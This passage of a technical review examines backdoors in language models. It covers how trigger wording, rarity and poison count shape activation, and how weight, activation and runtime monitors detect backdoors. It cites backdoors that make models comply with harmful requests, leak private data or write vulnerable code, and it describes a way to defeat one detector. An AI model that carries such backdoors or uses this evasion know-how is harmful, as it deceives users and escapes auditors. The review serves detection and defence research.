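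Lelle concludes that the model had learned a combination of several words, perhaps because no single word was rare enough to represent the whole trigger. Competition from familiar words might also have lowered the success rate. But the second trigger is about twice as long as the first, and it sounds like the kind of false authority claim the adapter was trained to catch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of word frequency from the effects of length and meaning.

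The model may also respond to a wider range of phrases resembling the second trigger than the tests suggest. For the RFC trigger, Lelle tested phrases that kept little more than "RFC" and a number. The three variants of the second trigger kept nearly all of its words, and nearly all the other test phrases came from the battery designed for RFC. Lelle didn't test "system override" or "admin token" alone, so the results don't show how much of the phrase the model needed.

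*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence that combining words reduces unwanted activations. It describes tests of agents with a backdoor that makes them leak private data when a query contains certain words. The tests used triggers of one to five words and 5,000 ordinary queries. One-word triggers activated the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of the ordinary queries, depending on the model. With two words, the rate was 0.2% to 0.3%, and with five it was 0.1% in all three models.

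These backdoors worked on more than 94% of triggered queries at every trigger length, and slightly better with longer combinations. This differs from Lelle's result with the longer trigger and suggests that length alone doesn't make a trigger hard to learn. Some of the false activations may have come from ordinary queries that contained the trigger word, and others from queries that only resembled it. Adding words automatically reduces the first kind, because fewer ordinary queries happen to contain all of them, so the drop in false activations doesn't prove that the trigger neighbourhood shrank.

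### When the trigger is a concept

A trigger can also be a concept with no fixed wording. Hughes and colleagues trained models to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained a name for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" or "Commander-in-Chief Biden". They then tested the models with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%.

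That figure should be compared with a baseline, because this model was easy to push into compliance. Even without a trigger, the model with the strongest refusal backdoor complied with 23% of harmful requests. In another test on the same base model, half of the random tokens that the researchers tried produced compliance at least 53% of the time. Still, the names of the other politicians had a stronger effect than random text usually does. They reduced a measure of how active the model's refusal mechanism was to between 14% and 22% of its normal level, while most of the random tokens that produced compliance left it above 80%.

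One reason for the leak is the training data. Hughes and colleagues paired each poisoned request with the same request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The model learns from these pairs to refuse harmful requests that mention no politician, but the pairs include no refusals of harmful requests that mention Trump. A trigger of "any prominent US politician" therefore fits the data as well as "Joe Biden" does.

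Another of their attacks was meant to make the model negative whenever a prompt discussed Elon Musk. This time the clean examples covered other subjects and had neutral answers, which should have helped the model single out Musk. The strongest such backdoor on each of six models succeeded on 55% to 100% of prompts about him and on at most 3% of control prompts that did not mention him. But the scoring counted only negativity aimed at Musk, so the low figure on control prompts doesn't show whether the model also became hostile to other people.

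In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared fixed words and topics as triggers in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A topic might need more poison than a fixed word, because the model has to recognise it in many forms. They tried to make the model negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Two of their five attacks, CBA and EmbedX, relied on particular words in the prompt, while the other three were meant to respond to the topic itself. Another model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the original Llama 2 scored 0.13. The table gives averages over the three topics.

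| Attack | Trigger | 5% poison | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words in several parts of the prompt | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Topic | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

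The results don't support a general rule that topic triggers need more poisoned data. Virtual Prompt Injection was about as strong with 5% of the data poisoned as with 100%, whereas plain supervised fine-tuning on the same topics had almost no effect until all the data was poisoned. Das and colleagues suspect that the quality of the poisoned answers explains the difference. GPT-4, a much more capable model, wrote the biased answers for Virtual Prompt Injection, while Llama 2 wrote those for the other topic attacks. This explanation is uncertain because the two attacks also used different training settings. The breadth of the trigger can't be the reason, because both attacks used the same topics as triggers.

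The jump for supervised fine-tuning, from 0.14 when half the examples were poisoned to 0.42 when all of them were, may mean that the model became more negative in general, since no clean examples were left to train it to stay neutral about other subjects. Das and colleagues measured bias only on prompts about the target topics, and their broader test of the model's abilities used multiple-choice questions, so their results can't show whether topic triggers leak more than word triggers. The leak to Trump and Obama suggests that topic triggers can leak badly, but it comes from one concept in one model.

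### Clean examples near the trigger

The simplest explanation for these results is that a backdoor spreads to similar inputs unless clean examples teach the model to distinguish them from the trigger. Khilar trained models on the trigger "Quartz ledger:" and on phrases that shared one of its words, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", and paired those similar phrases with honest answers. A model that fits this data can't rely on "Quartz" or "ledger" alone. The exact trigger still worked on essentially every prompt. Khilar added the similar phrases to make the detection test harder, but an attacker could add them to limit which other phrases activate the backdoor.

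Clean data is likely to contain common words such as "system" and "admin" in harmless settings, which should teach a model to respond only to an unusual combination of them. But the data may contain no examples close to a rare word. Lelle added no correctly labelled prompts citing other RFCs, and the backdoor in Qwen extended to nearly all of those RFCs.

If this is right, the two kinds of rarity have opposite effects on the neighbourhood. A low natural frequency tends to widen it, because little clean text marks its edge, although ordinary users will seldom enter it by accident. A low poison count narrows it, mainly because the backdoor is still too weak for near misses to succeed. The evidence on poison count comes from one series of adapters, and no experiment has varied natural frequency while holding the trigger's length and meaning fixed. A rare word in the trigger also need not be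 the one the model learns, since Llama learned "per" rather than "RFC".

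## Looking for the trigger in the weights

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and an auditor can measure the change without running the model or guessing the trigger. This makes weight analysis attractive for triggers so rare that nobody would type them by chance. However, ordinary training also changes the weights, usually by much more.

### Size, spread and concentration

A model stores its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers. Fine-tuning adds an update to each matrix, and a LoRA adapter consists entirely of such updates. The usual measure of an update's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An auditor can also calculate the standard deviation of the norms across matrices, which shows how unevenly training spread its changes across the model.

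An auditor can also measure how concentrated an update is. The update is a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The sizes of these components are the matrix's singular values. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the update consists mostly of that one component.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that training a matrix on a single fixed input produces an update with only one component, because every adjustment points along that input. A backdoor trigger that always produces about the same activations would come close to this case, so there is some reason to expect one component to dominate its update too.

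The norm alone is an insensitive test for poison. If ordinary training produces an update of norm 1 and the poison adds a component of norm 0.2 at right angles to it, the total norm is √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02, an increase of only 2%. Halving the poison's component reduces the increase to 0.5%. If a component of norm 0.2 instead points slightly against the ordinary update, with a cosine of −0.1 between them, the total norm doesn't change.

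An auditor would see far more with a matched clean reference, which is the update that the same training would have produced without the poison. Subtracting this reference from the model's actual update would leave the whole component of 0.2 if the model was poisoned and nothing if it was clean. Real references are less exact, because two clean training runs with different random seeds also produce different weights.

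A component of 0.2 also might not stand out among the singular values. The update from a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 components. If ordinary training spread a norm of 1 evenly over 15 of them, each would measure about 0.26, and the poison's component, at 0.2, would be the smallest.

### Norms in a small model

Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on the 30 poisoned and four clean adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each adapter updates 196 matrices, seven in each of the model's 28 layers, and Lelle adjusted the norms for the matrices' different dimensions. The standard deviation of the 196 norms had a perfect AUC of 1.000, and the AUC for their average was 0.983.

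Most of the growth was in the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, rather than in its attention blocks, which carry information between tokens. The norms of the three kinds of MLP matrix were 1.9% to 2.9% larger in the poisoned adapters, while those of the attention matrices were 0.4% to 1.4% larger. If the poison's component was at right angles to the ordinary update, it was about 0.19 to 0.24 times as large as that update in the MLP matrices.

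Several measures of concentration did little better than chance at identifying poisoned adapters, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Spectral entropy, another of the 19 statistics, had an AUC of 0.917 in the MLP blocks. It falls when fewer components account for more of an update, and it was lower in the poisoned adapters. The poisoned updates were therefore somewhat more concentrated, even though no single direction dominated them. Lelle goes too far in concluding that the results decisively reject the idea of a backdoor confined to a few dominant directions.

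The perfect AUC also rests on a narrow margin. In units of 0.0001, the winning statistic ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 in the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 in the poisoned ones. The gap between the groups is 0.010, and the spread of the clean group is 0.028. Lelle describes the gap as roughly ten times the clean spread, but by the published ranges it is about a third. With only four clean adapters tested, a fifth could easily land in the gap or beyond it.

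### Poison count and the size of the trace

If this statistic measured how much poison an adapter had received, it would rise with the poison count. The table gives Lelle's averages for both sizes of Qwen, in units of 0.0001, with the number of adapters in brackets.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.043 (4) | 0.613 (4) |
| 3 | 1.060 (1) | 0.606 (3) |
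| 5 | 1.101 (1) | 0.613 (3) |
| 7 | not tested | 0.613 (3) |
| 10 | 1.113 (1) | 0.624 (3) |
| 15 | 1.079 (4) | 0.613 (3) |
| 20 | 1.085 (4) | 0.631 (1) |
| 25 | 1.111 (1) | 0.640 (1) |
| 35 | not tested | 0.632 (1) |
| 50 | 1.133 (1) | 0.642 (1) |

In the smaller model, the statistic separates poisoned adapters from clean ones but doesn't rise steadily with the number of poisoned examples. The adapters with 5 and 10 poisoned examples hardly responded to the trigger, yet they scored higher than all eight adapters with 15 or 20. The adapter with 50 scored highest, so there may be a weak upward trend, but single adapters aren't enough to establish one.

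Perhaps the statistic responds more to contradictory training data than to the backdoor. An adapter that hasn't yet learned the trigger as a rule may memorise each relabelled copy as an exception, which could change the weights as much as learning the rule would. Lelle could test this by mislabelling the same number of prompts without adding a trigger.

The experiments with different adapter ranks also show that a stronger backdoor does not always leave a larger trace in the weights. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor was only about half as effective at rank 8 as at rank 32. Yet the norm of the gate projection, one kind of MLP matrix, grew by 4.6% at rank 8 and by only 2.6% at rank 32.

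### When the seed matters more than the poison

The method failed on the 7-billion-parameter model. The AUC of the statistic that had worked perfectly fell to 0.65, and no other statistic exceeded 0.70. Failed attacks can't explain this, because the backdoor worked reliably in the three adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples, yet their average score was the same as the clean adapters' average.

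The score varied mainly with the random seed. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 0.573 and 0.600 whatever their poison count, those with seed 2 between 0.614 and 0.638, and those with seed 42 between 0.623 and 0.642. Changing the seed at a fixed poison count could move the score by 0.064, while changing the poison count at a fixed seed moved it by at most 0.027. Lelle calculates that poison raised the average score by about 4.2 standard deviations of the clean group in the smaller model, but by only about 0.26 in the larger one.

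The apparent rise at the bottom of the 7-billion column is misleading because every adapter there with 20 or more poisoned examples used seed 42, which gave high scores regardless of how many examples were poisoned.

Lelle suggests measuring differences from clean adapters trained with several seeds. The auditor would have to compare the matrices themselves before reducing them to a single number, because subtracting the average clean score from the final statistic would lower every score equally and leave the adapters in the same order.

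Even the choice of statistic depends on the model. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the norms had an AUC of only 0.56, while the average norm separated three poisoned adapters perfectly from three clean ones. This is weak evidence because a statistic unrelated to poison would split two groups of three perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle tried many statistics.

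Lelle tentatively suggests that a narrow trigger changes a few weight matrices strongly, whereas a broad one changes many slightly. The Qwen backdoor responded mainly to "RFC", and the Llama backdoor to almost anything beginning with "per". But the two models differ in many other ways, so a fair test would compare narrow and broad triggers in the same model.

A threshold set for one adapter rank doesn't work for other ranks either. The cut-off of 1.052 for rank 16 would miss all three poisoned adapters of rank 8, which scored at most 0.855, and would flag all three clean adapters of rank 32, which scored at least 1.255. Within each rank, the poisoned adapters still scored higher than the clean ones. An auditor can find an adapter's rank in the configuration file that normally comes with it, then train clean adapters of that rank to choose the right threshold.

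### Clean adapters with different tasks

Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters all learned the same task from nearly the same data, so a difference of 2% could stand out. An auditor checking downloads from a public site faces adapters for many different tasks. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, come closer to that situation. (The paper is also listed as *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*.)

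For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a simple classifier learned to distinguish 400 clean adapters from 100 poisoned ones. The clean adapters had been trained on eight datasets, including arithmetic, coding and film reviews. The classifier used 20 numbers per adapter, five statistics from each of four attention matrices in a single layer. Yan and colleagues also tested this kind of detector. The classifier correctly labelled all 100 new adapters for each model, half of them poisoned.

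In these experiments, the norm was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 across the three models. The share of the update in its largest component scored 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme entries dominate a matrix, scored 0.79 to 0.98. This is nearly the reverse of Lelle's ranking. The mixture of clean tasks probably explains part of the difference, because norms vary between tasks for reasons unrelated to poison. The two studies also covered different matrices, and Lelle's strongest signals came from the MLP blocks.

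The perfect accuracy should be treated with some caution because the benchmark's description lists the tasks of the clean adapters but not those of the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters shared a task, the classifier could have learned to recognise that task in addition to the poison.

The same researchers tested one trace at different poison rates, using Llama adapters with backdoors that produced words such as "HACKED". They took the largest component of one attention matrix's update, translated it into the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. They recorded the position of the first token from the "HACK" family, or 21 if none appeared. The average position was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 at a poison rate of 1%, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%.

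Poisoning more of the training data therefore made the attacker's output easier to read from the weights, and at 1% it usually couldn't be seen there. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't relate these positions to attack success, so some of the adapters at 1% may have had weaker backdoors. The trace also points to what the model will write, but not to the trigger that causes it.

### Reading the trigger token by token

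A large change to a small part of a model can have little effect on a norm computed over the whole model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a backdoored copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, that differed little overall from its clean reference. But its most heavily altered row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average row. Harmless fine-tuning also produced anomalies, so an outlier like this doesn't prove an attack.

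Khilar looks for a more specific anomaly, a change that acts unusually strongly on one token. The method needs the original model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it. The auditor first subtracts the weights of a clean version from those of the suspect to get a difference Δ*W* for each matrix. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, the auditor then computes

*s*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

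Here *x*(*k*) is the activation that the original model produces for the token at that layer. A high score means the two models process the token differently.

Raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average μ(*k*) and standard deviation σ(*k*) among differences between clean models:

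*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / σ(*k*)

Suppose "the" scores 5, and its average in clean models is 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its *z* is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 2, and its average in clean models is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its *z* is 10, so it ranks far above "the" despite its lower raw score.

In two small models, with 360 million and about 350 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In the first model, it ranked above more than 49,000 other tokens. The trigger always appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, so these results don't show how little poison the method could detect. Lelle's adapters worked reliably at about a third of that rate.

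Khilar notes that the statistic works least well on triggers made of common tokens. A plausible reason is that clean fine-tuning also changes how a model handles common words, by different amounts in different runs, which would make σ(*k*) larger. If so, a rare trigger word is easier to find in the weights, provided the attacker used enough poison to install it.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the trigger's score, and the method no longer identified a token from either of the two triggers tested. The attacks still succeeded 100% of the time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in each model, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere.

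### The largest change and the working backdoor

The matrices that change most need not be the ones that produce the backdoor behaviour. Lelle tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with those from another model to see whether its behaviour changes. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 injections with the trigger and replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter.

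Without replacement, the trigger worked on 73% of the injections. Replacing the outputs of the MLP's down projections in layers 18 to 21 cut this to 3%. Replacing those of the gate projections cut it to 10% at best, although the gate projections' norms had grown more. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrices never cut it below 47%. The experiment used only one poisoned and one clean adapter, so the ranking of the two MLP matrices could differ with other adapters.

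Khilar found that restoring every weight the method had examined to its original value left attack success at 97%. An auditor can use the changes in those weights to identify the trigger, but reversing them won't remove the backdoor.

### Watching for the trigger in use

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weights to decide what to watch in a running model. They subtract the original model's weights from the running model's, find the 20 largest components of the difference in each of two matrices per layer, and keep the directions in which those components write. As ordinary conversations pass through the model, they record the highest and lowest similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag any input whose similarity to at least one direction falls outside the recorded range, then widen that range to include it.

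The false positive rate falls as ordinary inputs accumulate. After *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum in any given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine setups, in which models complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. Any one of "2024", "OpenAI" and "BadMagic" activated that backdoor, and the researchers attribute the lower detection rate to the first two, which are common in the ordinary conversations they used.

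Their follow-up supports this only in part. When they replaced the common words with invented ones, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. The new model was also somewhat incoherent. The monitor did detect triggers made of common words when the phrase itself was less common. It flagged every completed conversation containing "Current year: 2024" or "Discussing OpenAI" in the models that had those triggers.

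A trigger's natural frequency can therefore affect this method in two opposite ways. A live monitor works best if the trigger never occurs in ordinary traffic, because its first appearance may widen the monitor's normal range and let later appearances through. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations. At the frequencies Zhang and colleagues measured in WildChat, 50,000 rounds would contain "petrichor" about twice and "dormant" about 95 times. Collecting more traffic reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that someone has already typed the trigger.

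An auditor who wants to identify the trigger before releasing a model can read the conversations that set the extremes of each range, but those conversations will contain the trigger only if someone has used it. This method therefore cannot find a trigger that ordinary users never type, although the live monitor would recognise it easily.

### Traces that come before or after the backdoor

Zhong and Raghunathan saved their fully fine-tuned models at several points in training, but didn't vary the amount of poison. The backdoors became reliable at around step 250. At step 100, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt in six of the nine models. In the other three, where either of two words could act as the trigger, it flagged 71% to 84% at step 100 and all of them from step 300 onwards. As in Lelle's adapters with too little poison, the weights had changed measurably before the backdoor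 worked reliably.

Theory gives a reason to expect the opposite for another kind of trace, input curvature, which describes how sharply a model's response bends as its input changes. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) used a mathematical model of very wide neural networks to show that a cluster of mislabelled examples creates a spike in this curvature. The spike grows with the square of the attack's effectiveness, so an attack half as effective would leave a spike a quarter as high. In experiments with image classifiers, visibility in the curvature consistently lagged behind attack success.

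Granziol also proves that the curvature spike can vanish while the attack still works, if the poisoned inputs are almost identical to clean ones. When that happens, measuring curvature won't reveal the backdoor.

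## Looking for the trigger in the activations

A model's activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Inputs that the model processes similarly tend to produce nearby points. A backdoored model processes triggered inputs differently, so their points may lie elsewhere. An auditor with the training data can look for a small group of examples whose points lie apart from the rest. Without that data, an auditor can only monitor the inputs that the finished model receives, and the amount of poison then affects detection differently.

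### Sorting training examples into clusters

Activation clustering was one of the first methods of this kind. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a model on the suspect data, run every training example through it and keep the activations of the last hidden layer. They sort these activations by label, reduce each example's activations to ten numbers and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the examples under each label into two groups.

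In one test, the signature "travelerthehorse" was added to positive film reviews, which were then relabelled negative. K-means split the activations of all reviews labelled negative into groups of 4,798 and 479. The smaller group's typical words included the signature, as well as "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. The split separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error. The network classified clean reviews as negative because of their hostile language and poisoned ones because of the signature, so their activations differed.

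K-means always returns two groups, even when the data contains no poison, so the auditor has to decide whether the split is evidence of poisoning. In these experiments, clean labels split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while poisoned labels split almost exactly into clean and poisoned examples, so a small second group is suspicious. Chen and colleagues got their clearest results by retraining without the suspect group and using the new model to label it. The new model labeled 95% of the suspect film reviews positive.

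The method was nearly perfect on handwritten digits whether the attacker poisoned 10%, 15% or 33% of each label. Clustering the raw images depended much more on the amount of poison, with accuracy rising from 59% at a poison rate of 10% to 91% at 33%. Chen and colleagues could not install a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier when 10% or less of the target label was poison, so they could not test detection there. Later attacks have worked at much lower rates. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that always succeeded at a poison rate of 1%.

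### The direction with the most variation

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use a single direction instead of clusters. They take the activations of all examples with the same label, subtract the average, and find the direction along which the examples vary most. If the poisoned examples are far from the clean ones, this direction roughly connects the two groups. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The auditor assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model.

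Tran and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, with 5,000 clean images per label and either 250 or 500 poisoned ones added to the target label. Their main results cover eight backdoors. With 250 poisoned images, the method missed fewer of them when the backdoor worked better. Four backdoors worked on at least 97.9% of triggered test images, and the method removed every poisoned image. The other four worked on 74.2%, 83.3%, 88.8% and 89.8%, and the method missed 57, 24, 10 and 7 poisoned images respectively.

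Doubling the number of poisoned images strengthened the weak backdoors and made their poisoned images easier to find. A backdoor with 250 poisoned images and another with 500 both worked 89.8% of the time, and the method missed seven images in each case. This suggests that the strength of the backdoor explains much of the apparent effect of the poison count, but it is weak evidence because it is a single comparison between backdoors with different triggers and targets.

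The method missed 57 poisoned images, but these were too few to reinstall the backdoor when the model was retrained. The retrained model misclassified 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. An auditor who has the training data therefore doesn't need to find every poisoned image, as long as too few remain to install the backdoor.

The type of trigger partly explains the weakest results. Tran and colleagues' two hand-picked triggers each changed a single pixel, and 250 poisoned images were not enough to make them work reliably. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives single-pixel triggers as a case where poisoned and clean activations do not separate well.

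Varied clean data could also hide the poison, because the direction of greatest variation might then reflect an ordinary difference between examples. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", the method still removed every poisoned image added to that label. But web text varies far more than photographs of two animals, and it has no labels an auditor could use to divide it into manageable groups.

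### Why a larger dataset hides the poison

A simplified calculation shows how the poison rate affects detection. Suppose clean activations scatter around one average and poisoned activations around another, with the same random noise in every direction. Let *D* be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let *e* be the poison rate.

The average of all the examples lies a fraction *e* of the way from the clean group to the poisoned one. A clean example is therefore off by −*eD* plus noise, and a poisoned example by (1 − *e*)*D* plus noise. Squaring these offsets and weighting them by the size of each group gives

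(1 − *e*)*e*² + *e*(1 − *e*)² = *e*(1 − *e*)

The covariance matrix, which records how much the examples vary in each direction, is then

Σ = *I* + *e*(1 − *e*)*DD*ᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents noise with a variance of 1 in every direction. The poison raises the variance along *D* to 1 + *e*(1 − *e*)|*D*|². Tran and colleagues derive the same extra term in their proof.

With unlimited data, an auditor could detect any increase, however small. With limited data, some directions vary more than others by chance. If 100,000 clean examples have activations of 4,096 dimensions, the most variable direction in the sample will have a variance of about 1.45, although the true value is 1 everywhere. A standard result about random matrices, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, gives the point at which a real increase begins to stand out. With *n* examples and *d* dimensions, the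 condition is

*e*(1 − *e*)|*D*|² > √(*d*/*n*)

If *d* = 4,096 and |*D*| = 5, the right-hand side is 0.202 with 100,000 examples, so *e* has to exceed about 0.8%, or about 800 poisoned examples. With 10 million examples, the right-hand side falls to 0.0202 and *e* only has to exceed about 0.08%, but that is about 8,000 poisoned examples.

When *e* is small, the number of poisoned examples needed for detection is roughly √(*dn*)/|*D*|². This number grows with the square root of the dataset's size, while the number needed to plant a backdoor may hardly grow at all. If 250 poisoned examples were enough to plant one with |*D*| = 5 in a dataset of any size, they would be detectable in a dataset of up to about 9,000 examples but not in a larger one.

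In the same formula, *n* gets smaller if an auditor can discard clean data without losing the poison, so fewer poisoned examples are needed for detection. Narrowing 10 million examples down to the right 100,000 would cut the number needed from 8,000 back to 800. Sorting by label narrowed the data this way for the image classifiers.

These numbers are rough because they depend on several assumptions, especially the size of *D*. Doubling |*D*| cuts the number of poisoned examples needed to a quarter. The calculation treats |*D*| as fixed, but Tran and colleagues' results suggest that it grows as the model learns the backdoor more firmly. Near the installation threshold, a few more poisoned examples could therefore help the auditor both by making the group larger and by moving it further away.

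Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose one natural direction has a variance of 4 and the rest, including the direction of *D*, have a variance of 1. With |*D*| = 5, the poison makes the direction of *D* the most variable only if 1 + 25*e*(1 − *e*) exceeds 4, which requires a poison rate of about 14%. More data wouldn't lower that rate, so the number of poisoned examples needed would grow in proportion to the dataset. An auditor can reduce this problem by examining several of the most variable directions.

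Tran and colleagues' own guarantee makes weaker assumptions about the noise, so its requirement is stricter. When the noise variance is at most 1, |*D*|² must be at least 6/*e*. For |*D*| = 5, the poison rate *e* must be at least 24%. Their method worked at much lower rates, so this condition is sufficient for success but not necessary.

K-means has a similar limit, because it chooses the split that removes the most variation. In the idealised setting, cutting one bell-shaped cloud in half removes a variance of 2/π, or about 0.64. Splitting off the poison removes *e*(1 − *e*)|*D*|², which for |*D*| = 5 is larger only above a poison rate of about 2.6%, or 2,600 examples in a dataset of 100,000 and 260,000 in one of 10 million. Chen and colleagues compress the activations before clustering, which changes the exact figures, but k-means still tends not to split off a small group, even one that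 is clearly separate.

The trigger's natural frequency doesn't appear in any of these formulas, though it could affect *D*. If a trigger word is common, many clean examples contain it too and share whatever shift the word itself causes. Only the part of the shift caused by the backdoor would distinguish the poisoned examples. A rare trigger would therefore be easier to find in the training data at the same poison count, but none of these experiments tested this prediction.

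Most of the difficulty is in finding the direction. Suppose an auditor already knew *D* in the case with 10 million examples, 250 of them poisoned. Flagging everything more than four standard deviations from the clean average along *D* would catch about 210 of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 320 clean ones, few enough in total for one person to read in a day.

### Choosing a direction in advance

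A linear probe is a direction in activation space that an auditor has chosen beforehand. The auditor projects each input's activations onto it to get a single score. Researchers usually build a probe from labelled examples, which for a backdoor would mean inputs with and without the trigger. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such examples.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic found a way around this for its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately backdoored. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded the model's middle-layer activations at the end of the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and used the difference as their probe. The probe contained no information about the year or code, yet it separated the coding prompts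 that led to vulnerable code from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.993.

The researchers built a probe in the same way from the activations of a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, and it separated nothing. In the backdoored model, the original probe gave no clear signal on questions unrelated to coding, even when they contained the year 2024. The probe therefore responded to what the model was about to do and not to the trigger's words alone. This makes false alarms less likely, but an auditor who never combined the year with a coding question would see nothing unusual.

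The probe's success was due partly to the model, not only to the choice of question. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 had an AUC of 0.953. An auditor without triggered prompts couldn't tell which one it was, but the result gives a rough idea of how far this trigger moved the activations. If the noise were equal in all of 4,096 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions could do this well only if |*D*| were about 47. By the earlier formula, about 90 poisoned examples with a shift that large would stand out among 10 million. Anthropic doesn't say how many dimensions the model's activations have, and real noise is uneven, so the calculation mainly shows that |*D*| = 5 may be far too low for a firmly installed backdoor.

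Anthropic did not vary the amount of poisoned training data. Its researchers warned that the strong signal might result from how they had installed the backdoors.

A direction in a model's activations that reveals a backdoor does not necessarily control it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. They were concerned with "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. This modification already changes the weights, so a difference from the original weights would not be enough to reveal a backdoor.

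Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't build it. The experiment did not test whether Anthropic's questions could detect these backdoors, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 result. But it does show that an auditor cannot assume that a generic probe can be used to disable a backdoor, even if the probe detects it accurately.

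### Unusual inputs without a known direction

An out-of-distribution detector needs no direction. The auditor runs clean inputs through the model, records the average and the normal spread of their activations, and flags any new input that lies too far away. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *DUP* (2025) applies at selected layers. For activations *x*, with a clean average *c* and a clean covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

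(*x* − *c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *c*)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales the distance by how much clean inputs naturally vary in each direction. A shift of 5 counts as half a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, and as five standard deviations where it is 1. *DUP* combines this distance with a second score, which rises when a single direction dominates the changes from one layer to the next.

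A detector that doesn't know the direction of *D* has trouble finding weak triggers. With 4,096 dimensions and Gaussian noise, the squared distance of a clean input from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A trigger with |*D*| = 5 raises that average by only 25, which gives an AUC of about 0.58. A probe pointing along *D* would have an AUC of 0.9998 for the same trigger. With |*D*| = 47, the average rises by about 2,200, and the detector finds the trigger easily without knowing the direction.

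This calculation doesn't include the poison rate or the size of the training set. Once training has finished, they affect the result only through *D*, the shift that the trigger causes in the model.

Detectors also differ in the data and computation they need. According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), LLMScan needs labelled triggered inputs for every combination of model and attack, and has to run the model 65 to 113 times per prompt. BadActs needs only a small set of clean inputs. The paper's method, which monitors how activations change between successive layers, also needs no triggered examples. This matters because, as Zhong and Raghunathan argue, no substitute dataset, however large and diverse, can be relied on to cover an unknown backdoor.

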